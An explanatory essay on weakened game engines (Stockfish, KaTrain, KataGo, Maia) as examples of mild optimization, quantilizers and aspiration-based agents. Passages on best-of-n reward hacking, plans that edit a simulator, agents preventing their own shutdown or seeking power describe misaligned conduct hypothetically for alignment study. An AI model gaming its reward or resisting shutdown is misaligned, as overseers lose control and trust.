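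A queen-losing move becomes a candidate only if it is among the four best, so at most three moves can avoid the loss. This usually happens when the right move is obvious. Suppose the opponent has just captured Stockfish's queen and only one move recaptures. The other three candidates all leave the engine a queen down. It has about a 19% chance of playing one of them, while a beginner would rarely miss the recapture.

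The formula produces its worst errors where the candidate moves differ most, whether or not a person would find the position difficult. In a quiet position with four nearly equal moves, the random choice hardly matters. People tend to lose queens because they overlook something, whereas Stockfish loses one when its search has already found the capture and the formula overrides the result.

The same engine doesn't miss a checkmate in one move. It scores a forced mate so far above any ordinary advantage that the random numbers can't make up even 6% of the gap. At level 0, it may therefore leave its queen to be taken and, a few moves later, deliver mate at the first opportunity. This mix of elementary mistakes and perfect accuracy is a large part of why its play feels absurd.

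Even so, beginners have found it too strong. In 2015 Marco Costalba simplified an earlier formula, partly because users of a phone app had complained about level 0. The change lowered the engine's strength by about 170 Elo points at level 0, 130 at level 1 and only 8 at level 10, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20150129-2135* (2015).

### Limiting the search as well

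Lichess uses Fairy-Stockfish, a variant of the engine that accepts skill levels down to −20, and also limits search depth and thinking time. The ratings below are rough estimates from the forum thread *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, and the poster admits to more or less inventing the first three.

| Lichess level | Skill Level | Maximum depth | Time per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
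| 1 | −9 | 5 | 0.05 s | under 400 |
| 2 | −5 | 5 | 0.1 s | 500 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 0.15 s | 800 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 s | 1100 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 0.3 s | 1500 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 0.4 s | 1900 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | 0.5 s | 2300 |
| 8 | 20 | 22 | 1 s | 2800+ |

At Lichess level 6, which uses a Skill Level of 11, the engine would normally choose its move after searching to depth 12, but the depth limit stops the search at 8. If Fairy-Stockfish follows the same rule as Stockfish, it then chooses from the depth-8 scores. The depth limit affects levels 5 and 7 in the same way.

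In Stockfish's formula, a level of −4 would give a weakness of 128, so the push would cancel the whole gap and the engine would ignore its candidates' scores. Below −4, the push would exceed the gap and favor worse candidates. If Fairy-Stockfish kept the formula, Lichess level 2 would give away the queen more often than not in the two-move example. According to the forum thread on level 2, its opening moves come instead from a book of games by players rated 1000–1200.

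Some programmers would rather slow an engine down than add errors. One of them, who had added a strength limit to the engine Slowchess, wrote in the thread *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty* that he prefers to restrict how many positions it searches per second, partly because the engine then plays at the same level on different computers. He also dislikes engines that are programmed to play silly moves.

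A slower or shallower engine still plays the best move it can find, so its mistakes come from what its search missed. The Maia team found that depth-limited versions of Stockfish predicted human moves poorly, even though such mistakes sound more like human error. People miss short tactics in some positions and plan far ahead in others, whereas a depth limit applies to every position in much the same way.

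### Tension at the same rating

Weakened engines can also differ from people in the kind of positions they create. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) measured how many unresolved threats players leave on the board. They represented each position as a network of pieces and empty squares. Two pieces are linked if one can capture the other, or could recapture if the other were taken. A piece is also linked to any empty square where it could capture an opposing piece that moved there.

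Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table recording which pieces and squares are linked. This number lies between the average and the maximum number of links per piece or square, and it rises as the network becomes denser. A game's *tension load* is the sum of this number over the first 150 half-moves.

The researchers compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela. Tension peaked higher in the human games, which they attribute to memorized openings, and then fell faster. Grandmasters captured a piece on 20.2% of moves and the engines on 13.0%, so more pieces stayed on the board in the engine games.

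The engines in that comparison were far stronger than the people, and human tension load rises almost linearly with rating, so the comparison alone can't separate style from strength. Cerioli and colleagues therefore compared people's rapid games with games that Stockfish played against itself at depths of 1 to 5, matched by estimated rating. The engine still had a higher tension load at the same rating. This suggests that reducing search depth until the ratings match doesn't make the engine's games resemble people's.

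The size of the difference is uncertain. The estimated ratings come from older experiments under different conditions, and the researchers call them coarse approximations, with the greatest uncertainty at the shallowest depths. The starting positions may also have affected the difference, because Stockfish took over after 12 half-moves from a game between top players, while the ordinary players in the human sample chose their own openings. The study also limited depth instead of using Skill Level, so it didn't test the effect of Stockfish's random push.

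A separate simulation did add errors, by having the program play either a depth-1 Stockfish move or a random legal one at each turn. Entirely random play had the highest tension load, because random players seldom capture the pieces they could. Replacing even a small share of the random moves with engine moves reduced the load sharply. The load was lowest when roughly 40–70% of the moves came from the engine, and rose again as that share approached 100%.

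The researchers attribute this to random moves leaving pieces undefended, which the depth-1 engine immediately takes. Random errors and a shallow search therefore both weaken the engine but change the character of a game in different ways. Some mixture of the two might happen to match the human average for tension, but that would be weak evidence that the engine played like a person.

### How close this comes to quantilizing

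Skill Level behaves most like a quantilizer when several moves are about equally good. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and the scores of the best four are evenly spaced over a range of one pawn. At level 0, the engine plays the best move about 29% of the time and the fourth-best about 21%. A quantilizer with $q = 4/30$ and a base distribution that is uniform over legal moves would play each of the four 25% of the time.

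The resemblance disappears when one move scores far above the others. The engine then plays that move almost every time, so in a position with 30 legal moves, it is nearly 30 times as likely to play it as a random player is. A maximizer is exactly 30 times as likely, so the formula guarantees almost nothing that a maximizer doesn't. Random legal moves are also a poor standard of safety, since a player who makes them loses pieces constantly.

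A base distribution taken from human play would protect against errors in the proxy. Suppose the engine's evaluation is wrong about a strange move that people play once in 1,000 games, and ranks it first. A 0.1-quantilizer based on human moves would play it at most 1% of the time. Stockfish at level 0 would play it at least about a quarter of the time, because its formula doesn't include how often people play a move.

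Each level limits how bad a move can be, but only according to the engine's own scores. At level 10, the engine never plays a move that it scores more than about 3.5 pawns below the best. A quantilizer's guarantee covers harm that the score leaves out, whereas Stockfish's limit doesn't make a highly ranked move less likely if it causes such harm.

Choosing at random among the top few options can still help if only one of them is harmful. In the earlier example of 100 plans, where only the top-scoring plan was disastrous, picking evenly among the top four gives an average true value of 23.5, much better than the maximizer's −200 but worse than the 47.5 from picking evenly among all 100. The agent also still carries out the disastrous plan a quarter of the time.

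The benefit also depends on the other three plans being different in kind. A strong search often finds several versions of the same idea. The four highest-scoring plans for the power grid might all edit the simulator in slightly different ways, and choosing among them at random would barely change the risk of a blackout.

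## KaTrain's weak Go bots: the best of a few random moves

KaTrain is a program for playing and analyzing Go, built on KataGo. One of its weakened bots, the "pick" bot, is much closer to a quantilizer than Stockfish's Skill Level is. Stockfish scores its moves and then adds randomness, whereas the pick bot draws $n$ legal moves at random and plays the one KataGo's policy network rates highest. It doesn't search. A larger $n$ makes it stronger because the sample is more likely to include a good move.

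### Matching the number of draws to a rank

Go players place stones on the 361 points of a 19×19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free stone the weaker player gets at the start. There is no rank of zero, so a 10-kyu player is 12 ranks below a 3-dan player.

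KaTrain's developer, sanderland, wrote in the forum thread *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain* (2020) that the bot originally drew a random sample of 5 moves plus about a third of the legal ones, or 124 on an empty board. A contributor called bale-go tested the bot against GnuGo, an older program of about 8 kyu, and reported in the GitHub thread *AIs calibrated to kyu/dan strength with easier to understand settings* (2020) that it always gained a huge advantage in the opening, then made endgame blunders that even a weak player would notice.

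bale-go's version keeps $n$ constant throughout the game. As the board fills up, the same number of draws covers more of the remaining moves. With 31 draws, the bot's average choice is the network's 11th-ranked move on an empty board and its 5th-ranked move when 150 legal moves remain.

To calibrate the bot, bale-go adjusted $n$ until it played even games against programs of known rank, with at least 10 games per opponent.

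| Opponent | Approximate rank | $n$ for even games | $n$ from fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo, level 8 | 10 kyu | 24 | 24 |
| GnuGo, level 10 | 8 kyu | 30 | 31 |
| GnuGo, level 10, with 4 handicap stones | 4 kyu | 49 | 52 |
| Pachi, weaker setting | 3 kyu | 66 | 60 |
| Pachi, stronger setting | 3 dan | 115 | 116 |

The fitted formula is

$$n = 10^{\,1.9482 - 0.05737k}$$

where $k$ is the kyu rank, with 1 dan counting as 0 and 3 dan as −2. Each extra rank takes about 14% more draws, and doubling $n$ adds about five ranks. bale-go noted that extending the line to 361 draws gives roughly 10 dan, which would suit perfect play. But a bot that draws every legal move just plays the network's top choice, and the network alone was only about 4 or 5 dan. The line must therefore flatten somewhere above 3 dan.

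KaTrain released the calibrated bot in 2020 for ranks from 15 kyu to 3 dan. Versions of it played people on the Online Go Server (OGS) and stayed within about two ranks of their targets, except for an 18-kyu version that varied more. Those ranks are on an old scale, since OGS raised its players' ranks in January 2021, according to its *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021). The calibration may also have drifted as KaTrain adopted newer networks. In *How to configure AI strength to approximate human ~6D in KaTrain*, kenming reports being ranked 6 dan on another server but unable to beat the 3-dan setting consistently, though ranks differ between servers.

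The bots' mistakes were also about as large as those of people of the same rank. When sanderland plotted the points each group lost per move, the distributions nearly matched, although the 18-kyu bot was a little too weak. The bots may still have made their mistakes in different positions than people did. A bot that misses an obvious capture but solves a hard problem can have the same distribution as a person who sees the capture but fails the problem.

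### The guarantee from a random draw

Suppose a position has $N$ legal moves. A player who moves at random plays each of them with probability $1/N$. The pick bot can only play a move it has drawn, and it draws any particular move with probability $n/N$, so it is at most $n$ times as likely as the random player to play that move. Its expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times that of random play, which is the same guarantee a quantilizer has with a uniform base distribution and $q = 1/n$.

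The two differ in how they use the probability they are allowed. The pick bot plays the network's $r$-th choice only if it draws that move and its other $n-1$ draws all rank lower. The chance of this is

$$P(r) = \binom{N-r}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

which equals $n/N$ for the top move and falls gradually after that. With 24 draws on an empty board, the bot plays a move from outside the network's top 15 about 35% of the time. The matching quantilizer spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the top 15.

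| On an empty board | Pick, $n=24$ | Quantilizer, $q=1/24$ | Pick, $n=115$ | Quantilizer, $q=1/115$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the top move | 6.6% | 6.6% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Average rank of the move played | 14.5 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| KL divergence from random play | 3.25 bits | 4.57 bits | 5.67 bits | 6.72 bits |

The quantilizer plays better moves on average under the same cap, as Taylor's theorem implies. It also has a higher KL divergence from random play, because it gives nearly every move it uses the maximum probability the cap allows.

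Researchers call the pick bot's procedure *best-of-n*, and they usually give its KL divergence as

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits and gives 3.20 for $n = 24$ and 5.42 for $n = 115$. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that for independent draws the formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed 1 bit, however large $n$ is. KaTrain never draws the same move twice, so its draws aren't independent, which puts the figures in the table slightly above the formula's values.

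The guarantee is useful only against harms that random play rarely causes. If a single point on the empty board were disastrous for some reason the network had missed, a random player would choose it 0.28% of the time, and the bot at most 6.6% of the time with 24 draws or 31.9% with 115. But if more than 15 of the 361 points were disastrous, the bound for 24 draws would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing, and with 115 draws this would happen at four points. Most random moves in Go are bad, so the bound doesn't limit how often the bot makes ordinary mistakes.

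Developers of language models use best-of-n with a much better source of options: they draw several answers from a trained model and keep the one that scores highest on a reward function. Selection still makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely, but the starting point is now a model whose typical answers are sensible. The highest-scoring answer can still be a bad one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which true reward improves as $n$ grows and then falls past a threshold, much as in the example of 100 plans. The theory also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

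### Why the bot needs an override

A group of stones with only one adjacent empty point left is in *atari*, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. Suppose a large group is in atari and only one of the 200 legal moves saves it. Almost any human player would save the group, but a bot with 24 draws finds the saving move only 12% of the time, and a bot with 115 draws finds it only 58% of the time.

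KaTrain therefore has an *override*. If the policy network gives its top move a high enough probability, the bot skips the random draw and plays that move. The threshold was originally 0.95. bale-go found that 0.8 removed the obvious blunders in the opening, but that the endgame needed about 0.6, and so made the threshold fall as the board fills up:

$$0.4\left(1 + \frac{N}{361}\right)$$

With 200 legal moves, this comes to 0.62.

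A tournament among KaTrain's bots suggests how much the override contributes. The original pick bot and the calibrated 6-kyu bot had nearly equal ratings, 1045 and 1026. The 6-kyu bot draws only about 40 moves, while the original draws more than that until about 106 legal moves remain. The 6-kyu bot's lower override threshold probably made up for most of the disadvantage of drawing fewer moves.

The network's probability is an imperfect sign of urgency. If two different moves would save a group, the network may give each about 0.5, so the override doesn't apply. A bot that draws 24 of 200 moves will then draw at least one of those two only 23% of the time. In the opening, the network may give a standard corner move more than 0.8 even though many other moves are reasonable.

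The 18-kyu bot draws only 8 moves, which is below the threshold. In one logged game, the network gave each of its top two moves a probability of about 25%, but the best of the 8 moves drawn was the network's 38th choice, at 0.04%, and playing it lost about 16 points. sanderland considered this a major weakness of the method, because the bot regularly misses every good move and has to choose among bad ones whose order is nearly random. bale-go replied that people also play moves that the network gives a very low probability. In bale-go's test with 30 draws, only 8% of the bot's moves had a probability below 0.1%, and all of those came in the first 25 moves, when placing a stone one line further from the edge can make a move look improbable.

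Lowering the threshold further would remove more blunders but also make the bot stronger. In *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*, sanderland warns that a bot with slightly too much of this tuning can accidentally reach a high dan rank. Checking its moves with a real search could produce a "15-kyu" bot that suddenly plays like a top professional when the opponent invades its territory.

### What the override does to the guarantee

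When the override applies, the bot always plays the network's top move. With 200 legal moves, that move is 200 times as likely as under random play, which exceeds the bound of 24 and is the same as for a maximizer. The bound still holds on turns when the bot draws at random, but not for the game as a whole. It also fails where a hidden error in the network would matter most, because a move that the network wrongly rates very highly is the kind that triggers the override.

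Strong networks do make such errors. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a program trained to exploit KataGo's network without search won all 1,000 of its games. It led the network to form a large circular group, then captured that group. The games show that a network can play very well against people and still choose badly in positions an adversary seeks out. But ordinary opponents seldom create such positions, and the games don't reveal how high a probability the network gave to each losing move.

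The uniform base distribution forces a designer to choose between an agent that regularly misses obviously necessary moves and one whose guarantee has gaps. Using a model of human play as the base can avoid this. Suppose the model gives a 95% probability to the move that saves the group. A quantilizer with $q = 1/24$ that ranks this move first will always play it. The move is then only 1.05 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the agent keeps its guarantee without needing an exception.

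A forum user, Limeztone, similarly proposed training a small network on human games to predict how likely a person is to play each move, and preventing KaTrain's weakened bot from skipping the likely ones. Another user, Bill Spight, objected that some versions of the program Crazy Stone had trained on weak human play and still misjudged simple situations, possibly because those situations were too rare in the data. At the time, sanderland thought the improvement might not justify running a second network. KaTrain has since added bots that use KataGo's own human-trained network.

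### Weighting moves by points or by probability

Two other KaTrain bots give every move they consider some chance and favour the better ones. The *score-loss* bot runs KataGo's normal search and chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-s \times \text{points lost}}$$

where $s$ is the strength setting. At $s = 0.5$, a move that loses 2 points is 37% as likely as the best move, and one that loses 10 points is 0.7% as likely. The *policy-weighted* bot does no search. It discards moves below a small policy probability, 0.1% in one of sanderland's examples, and draws from the rest with weights that depend on their policy probabilities.

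The ranks below come from the bots' games on OGS, as KaTrain's 2020 manual reported them.

| Bot | Approximate rank | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original pick | 8 kyu | Very bad moves when the draw contains nothing good |
| Calibrated pick | 15 kyu to 3 dan | Missed urgent moves when the override doesn't apply |
| Score-loss | 8 kyu to 4 dan or above | Odd openings, careless endgames, and too much skill at saving and capturing groups |
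| Policy-weighted | 12 kyu to 2 dan | Occasional blunders from not looking ahead |
| Network's top move every time | 5 dan | Occasional tactical errors |

The score-loss bot hardly ever ignores an atari on 20 stones. That mistake loses about 40 points, so at $s = 0.5$ it is about 500 million times less likely than the best move. But the bot is equally unlikely to miss a difficult corner problem worth the same number of points, and people miss those often. Its endgame is weak because a one-point loss barely reduces a move's probability, although one point is a serious mistake at that stage.

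sanderland liked playing the policy-weighted bot best. A forum user of about 4 or 5 kyu found that a game against it felt natural for about 150 moves. It then played strangely once it was behind and overlooked immediate threats late in the endgame. It also wasted ko threats, the forcing moves that players save for fights in which they take turns capturing the same stone. sanderland's guess was that the network rates such forcing moves fairly highly and that wasting one costs few points, in which case neither kind of weighting would discourage it.

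Neither bot has a cap like the pick bot's, so both share the weakness of Stockfish's Skill Level. If the program overvalues a harmful move, the bot is more likely to play it, however rarely people do. The policy-weighted bot samples from the moves a very strong program tends to play, and that distribution already includes the program's errors.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried a similar weighting on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, the top-scoring one was increasingly likely to be one whose predicted score was too high. The researchers then drew 75 candidates and chose among them at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. This reduced the problem only modestly, and no single setting gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest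 violations under every type of scoring error. The method keeps the best-of-n cap because the candidates come from the robot's own model before any scoring.

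## Go engines that aim to win, not to win by much

Stockfish's Skill Level and KaTrain's bots weaken an engine's play without changing its goal. A designer could instead give a system a modest goal and let it play at full strength. Go offers a test of this idea because DeepMind's AlphaGo and many of its successors aim only to win, and treat a half-point win the same as a 50-point win.

### Why a winning engine gives up points

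Suppose an engine is ahead and is choosing between two moves. An invasion wins by 30 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. A quiet defensive move wins by half a point 99% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. The invasion has an average margin of 26 points and the defensive move an average of about half a point, but the engine plays the defensive move because it maximizes its chance of winning.

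People do this too. Wu notes that experts simplify the position when they are winning and complicate it when they are losing. But AlphaGo also gave up points for no clear benefit. According to Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, it is known for inferior endgame moves. They cite a book on AlphaGo's games for examples, including moves 210 and 214 of one game. Their explanation uses a curve for the chance of winning:

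$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(m + x)}}$$

Here $m$ is the expected final margin, $x$ is any bonus points given to the player, and $\beta$ is higher when the score is more settled. With $\beta = 1$, an engine that leads by 10 points has a 99.995% chance of winning. If it gives up 3 points, it still has a 99.91% chance. With a lead of only one point, the same mistake would lower its chance from 73% to 12%. Errors in the network's estimates can easily hide a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an engine with a big lead can hardly distinguish a good move from one that gives up a few points.

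### Making the margin matter

Morandin and colleagues built SAI (Sensible Artificial Intelligence) to play for points on a 9×9 board. Instead of a single winning chance, its network estimates the chance of winning at different values of *komi*, the points White receives for moving second. Each game gives only a win or a loss at one komi, so the researchers restarted some training games from the middle, with the komi adjusted to make the position even.

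SAI can then judge its moves as if it had already given away part of its lead. It averages its winning chance over a range of imagined handicaps, and two settings fix the ends of that range. At one extreme the engine uses its true winning chance, and at the other it treats every game as even and tries to win every point. In the 10-point-lead example, averaging over handicaps from 0 to 8.9 points makes the 3-point mistake easy to see, because the engine's estimate falls from 0.97 to 0.77.

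SAI's strongest networks could concede up to 6 points to two weaker SAI networks and still win more than 70% of their games as White. SAI also won four of five games against Oh Chimin, a 7-dan player of professional level. In the last of them it played Black and gave White a komi of 13.5, although it estimated that 7 would be fair. However, high settings for pursuing points seemed to harm SAI's performance during training, so the team mostly kept them at or near zero.

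KataGo keeps the goal of winning and adds a smaller one. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the engine adds a score term:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{B}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin, $x_0$ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, $B$ is the length of the board's side, and $c$ is the weight. The curve is steepest around $x_0$ and flattens on both sides. Wu chose this shape to reward simple, likely gains without making the engine chase huge, improbable ones.

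The weight sets how much safety the engine trades for points. The table applies it to the choice between the invasion and the defensive move, on a 19×19 board where the engine's predicted winning margin is 20 points.

| Weight $c$ | Value of the invasion | Value of the defensive move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (winning only) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Wu started training with a weight of 0.5 on the score term, lowered it to 0.4 and then 0.3, and used 0.25 in test matches. At any of these weights, a certain win by half a point is still worth more than any certain loss. He wanted the score term partly because people find it useful to study the best line of play even after the game is decided. The term also improved training. When one side is far ahead, moves barely differ in their chance of winning, but a move that gains points would usually be good in a close game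 too.

### A bounded goal pursued without limit

Both changes made the engines optimize for more than AlphaGo did, which might suggest that AlphaGo was a mild optimizer. Its behavior resembles what Herbert Simon called *satisficing* in 1956, which means searching through the options until one is good enough. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) adds that a satisficer targets a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it reaches that range.

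AlphaGo needs to win by only half a point, but it maximizes its *probability* of doing so, like the maximizer that keeps making sure one car is pink. Its quiet defensive moves come from a search for the safest possible win, not from restraint, and it gives up extra points because its goal doesn't count them. This is harmless in Go. But an agent in the world could make itself more certain of reaching its own modest goal by using up money or electricity that other people need, or by preventing them from switching it off.

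A satisficing engine would stop searching once it found a move with, say, a 95% chance of winning. KataGo did something similar in its training games. When the losing side's estimated chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searched less on each move instead of resigning. This saves computation, but a satisficing agent could still build a maximizer or, as Stuart Armstrong has pointed out, turn itself into one.

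### Aiming at a value instead of a minimum

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, a project that tries to close this loophole. Its agents have an *aspiration*, a value or range that some quantity should reach on average. An agent told to pick at least 20 apples can still pick every apple in the orchard, but one told to pick 20 on average misses its target if it picks too many.

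The project's post *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* explains the method with a robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, where it buys either 3 or 6 apples. It can also take public transportation, which has a one-third chance of arriving too late, or stay at home. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples. For each action, the robot first works out the lowest and highest average it could obtain afterward and moves the target to the nearest value in that range.

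| Action | Possible average | Adjusted target |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Public transportation | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot then picks two candidate actions, one with an adjusted target at or below 2.5 and one with an adjusted target at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average target 2.5. If the candidates are staying at home and walking, it walks and buys 3 apples with probability 5/6.

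If the candidates are staying at home and public transportation, the agent always takes public transportation. Its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, it sets a new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It reaches the market two-thirds of the time, so the overall average is again 2.5. The method works because the target keeps the same relative position after every step. The SatisfIA team proved that the method always meets a feasible target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct.

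Meeting a target on average isn't necessarily safe. In the post's example, an agent asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm favors intermediate actions to avoid this, but doesn't rule out extremes. If the agent takes an action whose range doesn't include the target, it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. The team suggests calculating the ranges from more moderate policies.

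### Choosing among acceptable plans

A maximizer usually has only one best plan, but many plans can meet an aspiration, so the designer can use separate safety criteria to choose among them. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, propose measuring the agent's *disordering potential*, meaning how unpredictable it could make the future if it tried. An agent that could bring about any of four final outcomes has a disordering potential of 2 bits, and one with a single possible outcome has 0. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy. This policy could be learned from people, and would then serve as a base distribution.

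The algorithm also handles goals that involve several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. A designer can set a minimum probability for a good event and a maximum for a bad one, if both limits can be met together.

Dima and colleagues recommend choosing actions at random, with safer-looking ones more likely, because safety criteria are proxies too. They compare this to a quantilizer, since a random choice is unlikely to pick an action that is harmful in some special way.

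A small example from the project shows that a sensible criterion can work badly. An agent has a week to gather 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. One rule meant to discourage extreme actions made it pick six on each of the first two days. A similar rule made it pick none on the first four days and six on each of the last two. The team thinks this happened because the rules look only one step ahead, and has proposed criteria that look further.

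Tests of the approach have mostly measured whether agents can hit their targets. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an intern supervised by Heitzig trained agents to earn a chosen amount of reward. The results were promising in simple tasks where the agent repeatedly chose between a few options with noisy rewards, but worse in more complex ones. Hitting a target requires accurate estimates of future reward, whereas an ordinary learning agent only has to identify the best action. The trained agents often underestimated future rewards, so they started by collecting as much as possible, overshot the target, and later learned to avoid rewards towards the end.

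Dima and colleagues ran their own simulations, mostly to estimate how much computation the planning method needs. Neither set of experiments tested whether aspirations reduce harm when the proxy is flawed, which is the main reason to use them.

### Whether agents with modest targets seek power

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that avoiding maximization doesn't remove the incentive to seek power. Suppose a robot can get a cherry without gaining any power, but needs power to be able to choose an apple or a banana. The three fruits are worth 1, 2 and 3 to it in some order, and it wants a fruit worth exactly 2. The cherry is worth 2 in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the robot needs power even though it isn't maximizing anything. In the real world, staying active and acquiring resources makes far more outcomes possible than shutting down does, so the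 imbalance could be much larger.

Turner's theorems cover satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and any other agent that chooses using only the expected utility of its options. They don't cover imitation of people, which is biased towards what people normally do. They also concern choosing among outcomes, whereas an agent that takes random actions usually gains no power.

The SatisfIA team replied that Turner's argument seems to assume an agent that picks at random among acceptable plans, whereas their agents would choose using safety criteria, including measures of the agent's own power. They agree that random choice alone isn't enough, since dangerous plans may not be rare among those that meet a target. They say aspirations may be necessary for safety but don't claim they are sufficient.

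This is a good reply when the robot can meet its target in several ways. If either the cherry or the apple is acceptable, a penalty on power makes the robot take the cherry. But if only the apple will do, the robot has to gain power or miss its target, so the designer also needs to avoid setting such targets.

The reply also depends on measuring power well. The project's software, *webppl agents satisfia*, includes a measure based on how wide a range of totals the agent could still reach. For the shopping robot, the totals are the numbers of apples it could end up with. If the robot took control of the town's buses without changing how many apples it could buy, its power by this measure would stay the same.

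Researchers also disagree about how often the incentive would matter in practice. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much. We can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

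In a later paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a different kind of goal. Their agent "softly" maximizes people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, with extra weight on avoiding inequality and risk. They cautiously suggest that this might be safer than maximizing utility directly. The agent's effect on people's power becomes part of its goal, but the agent can then exploit any error in how that power is measured.

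## Maia: imitating people of a chosen rating

The engines described so far all choose moves by estimating how good the moves are. Maia, which a team of academic and Microsoft researchers released in 2020, instead plays the move it predicts a person of a given rating would play. Its policy is the kind of base distribution a quantilizer needs.

### Nine networks trained on human games

Maia uses AlphaZero's network design, but its policy learns to predict the next move in human games on Lichess instead of the moves its own search would choose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in its band. The researchers excluded very fast games and any moves made with less than 30 seconds left, since people in a hurry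 often move almost at random.

Maia plays the move its policy rates most likely for a human, given the current position and the last six moves by each side. It doesn't search. Adding even a small tree search made it 5 to 10 percentage points worse at predicting human moves, presumably because search favors strong moves over the ones people usually play. Later engines reduce this problem by penalizing the search for straying from moves people are likely to play.

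For the test, the researchers drew 10,000 games per band from a month they had kept out of the training data. They skipped each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, leaving about 500,000 positions per band. They ran Maia on these positions, along with 15 depth-limited versions of Stockfish and eight versions of Leela of very different strengths. The table shows the rating band that each engine predicted best. Leela's version numbers are ratings on the project's internal scale.

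| Engine | Band it predicted best | Move-matching accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every version of Stockfish predicted the moves of the strongest players in the test best. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the players' ratings, and the 2700 version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia network was most accurate close to its own rating and less accurate for players rated much higher or lower. Its accuracy usually peaked one rating band above its own, perhaps because better players are more consistent and therefore easier to predict.

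CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, found this surprising because weak play could have been a mixture of good moves and unpredictable, random blunders, which is roughly what Stockfish's Skill Level produces. When a person makes a mistake as bad as giving away a queen, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained another network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. Given the position, the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's evaluation, it was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

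### One network for every rating

Because the nine networks were trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating level to the next. One network might predict that players will find the correct move in a position, the next that slightly better players will blunder, and the one after that that still better players will find it again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine with a single network, Maia-2, that takes both players' ratings as input. The predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for the original networks and 27% for Maia-2.

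Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The first part of the network turns the board into a set of features without using the ratings. The second part uses attention, a mechanism in which each feature has a *query* that determines which other features it draws on. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

$$Q^* = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W$$

where $Q$ is the original query, $e_a$ and $e_o$ are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent, $\oplus$ joins them end to end, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The same board features can therefore lead to different moves at different ratings, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) later used to study what the network still represents at low settings. Changing the mover's rating changes Maia-2's first choice in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating does so in up to 6%.

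Maia-3 drops the bands. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, gave it two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and blend them for any rating $k$ in between:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

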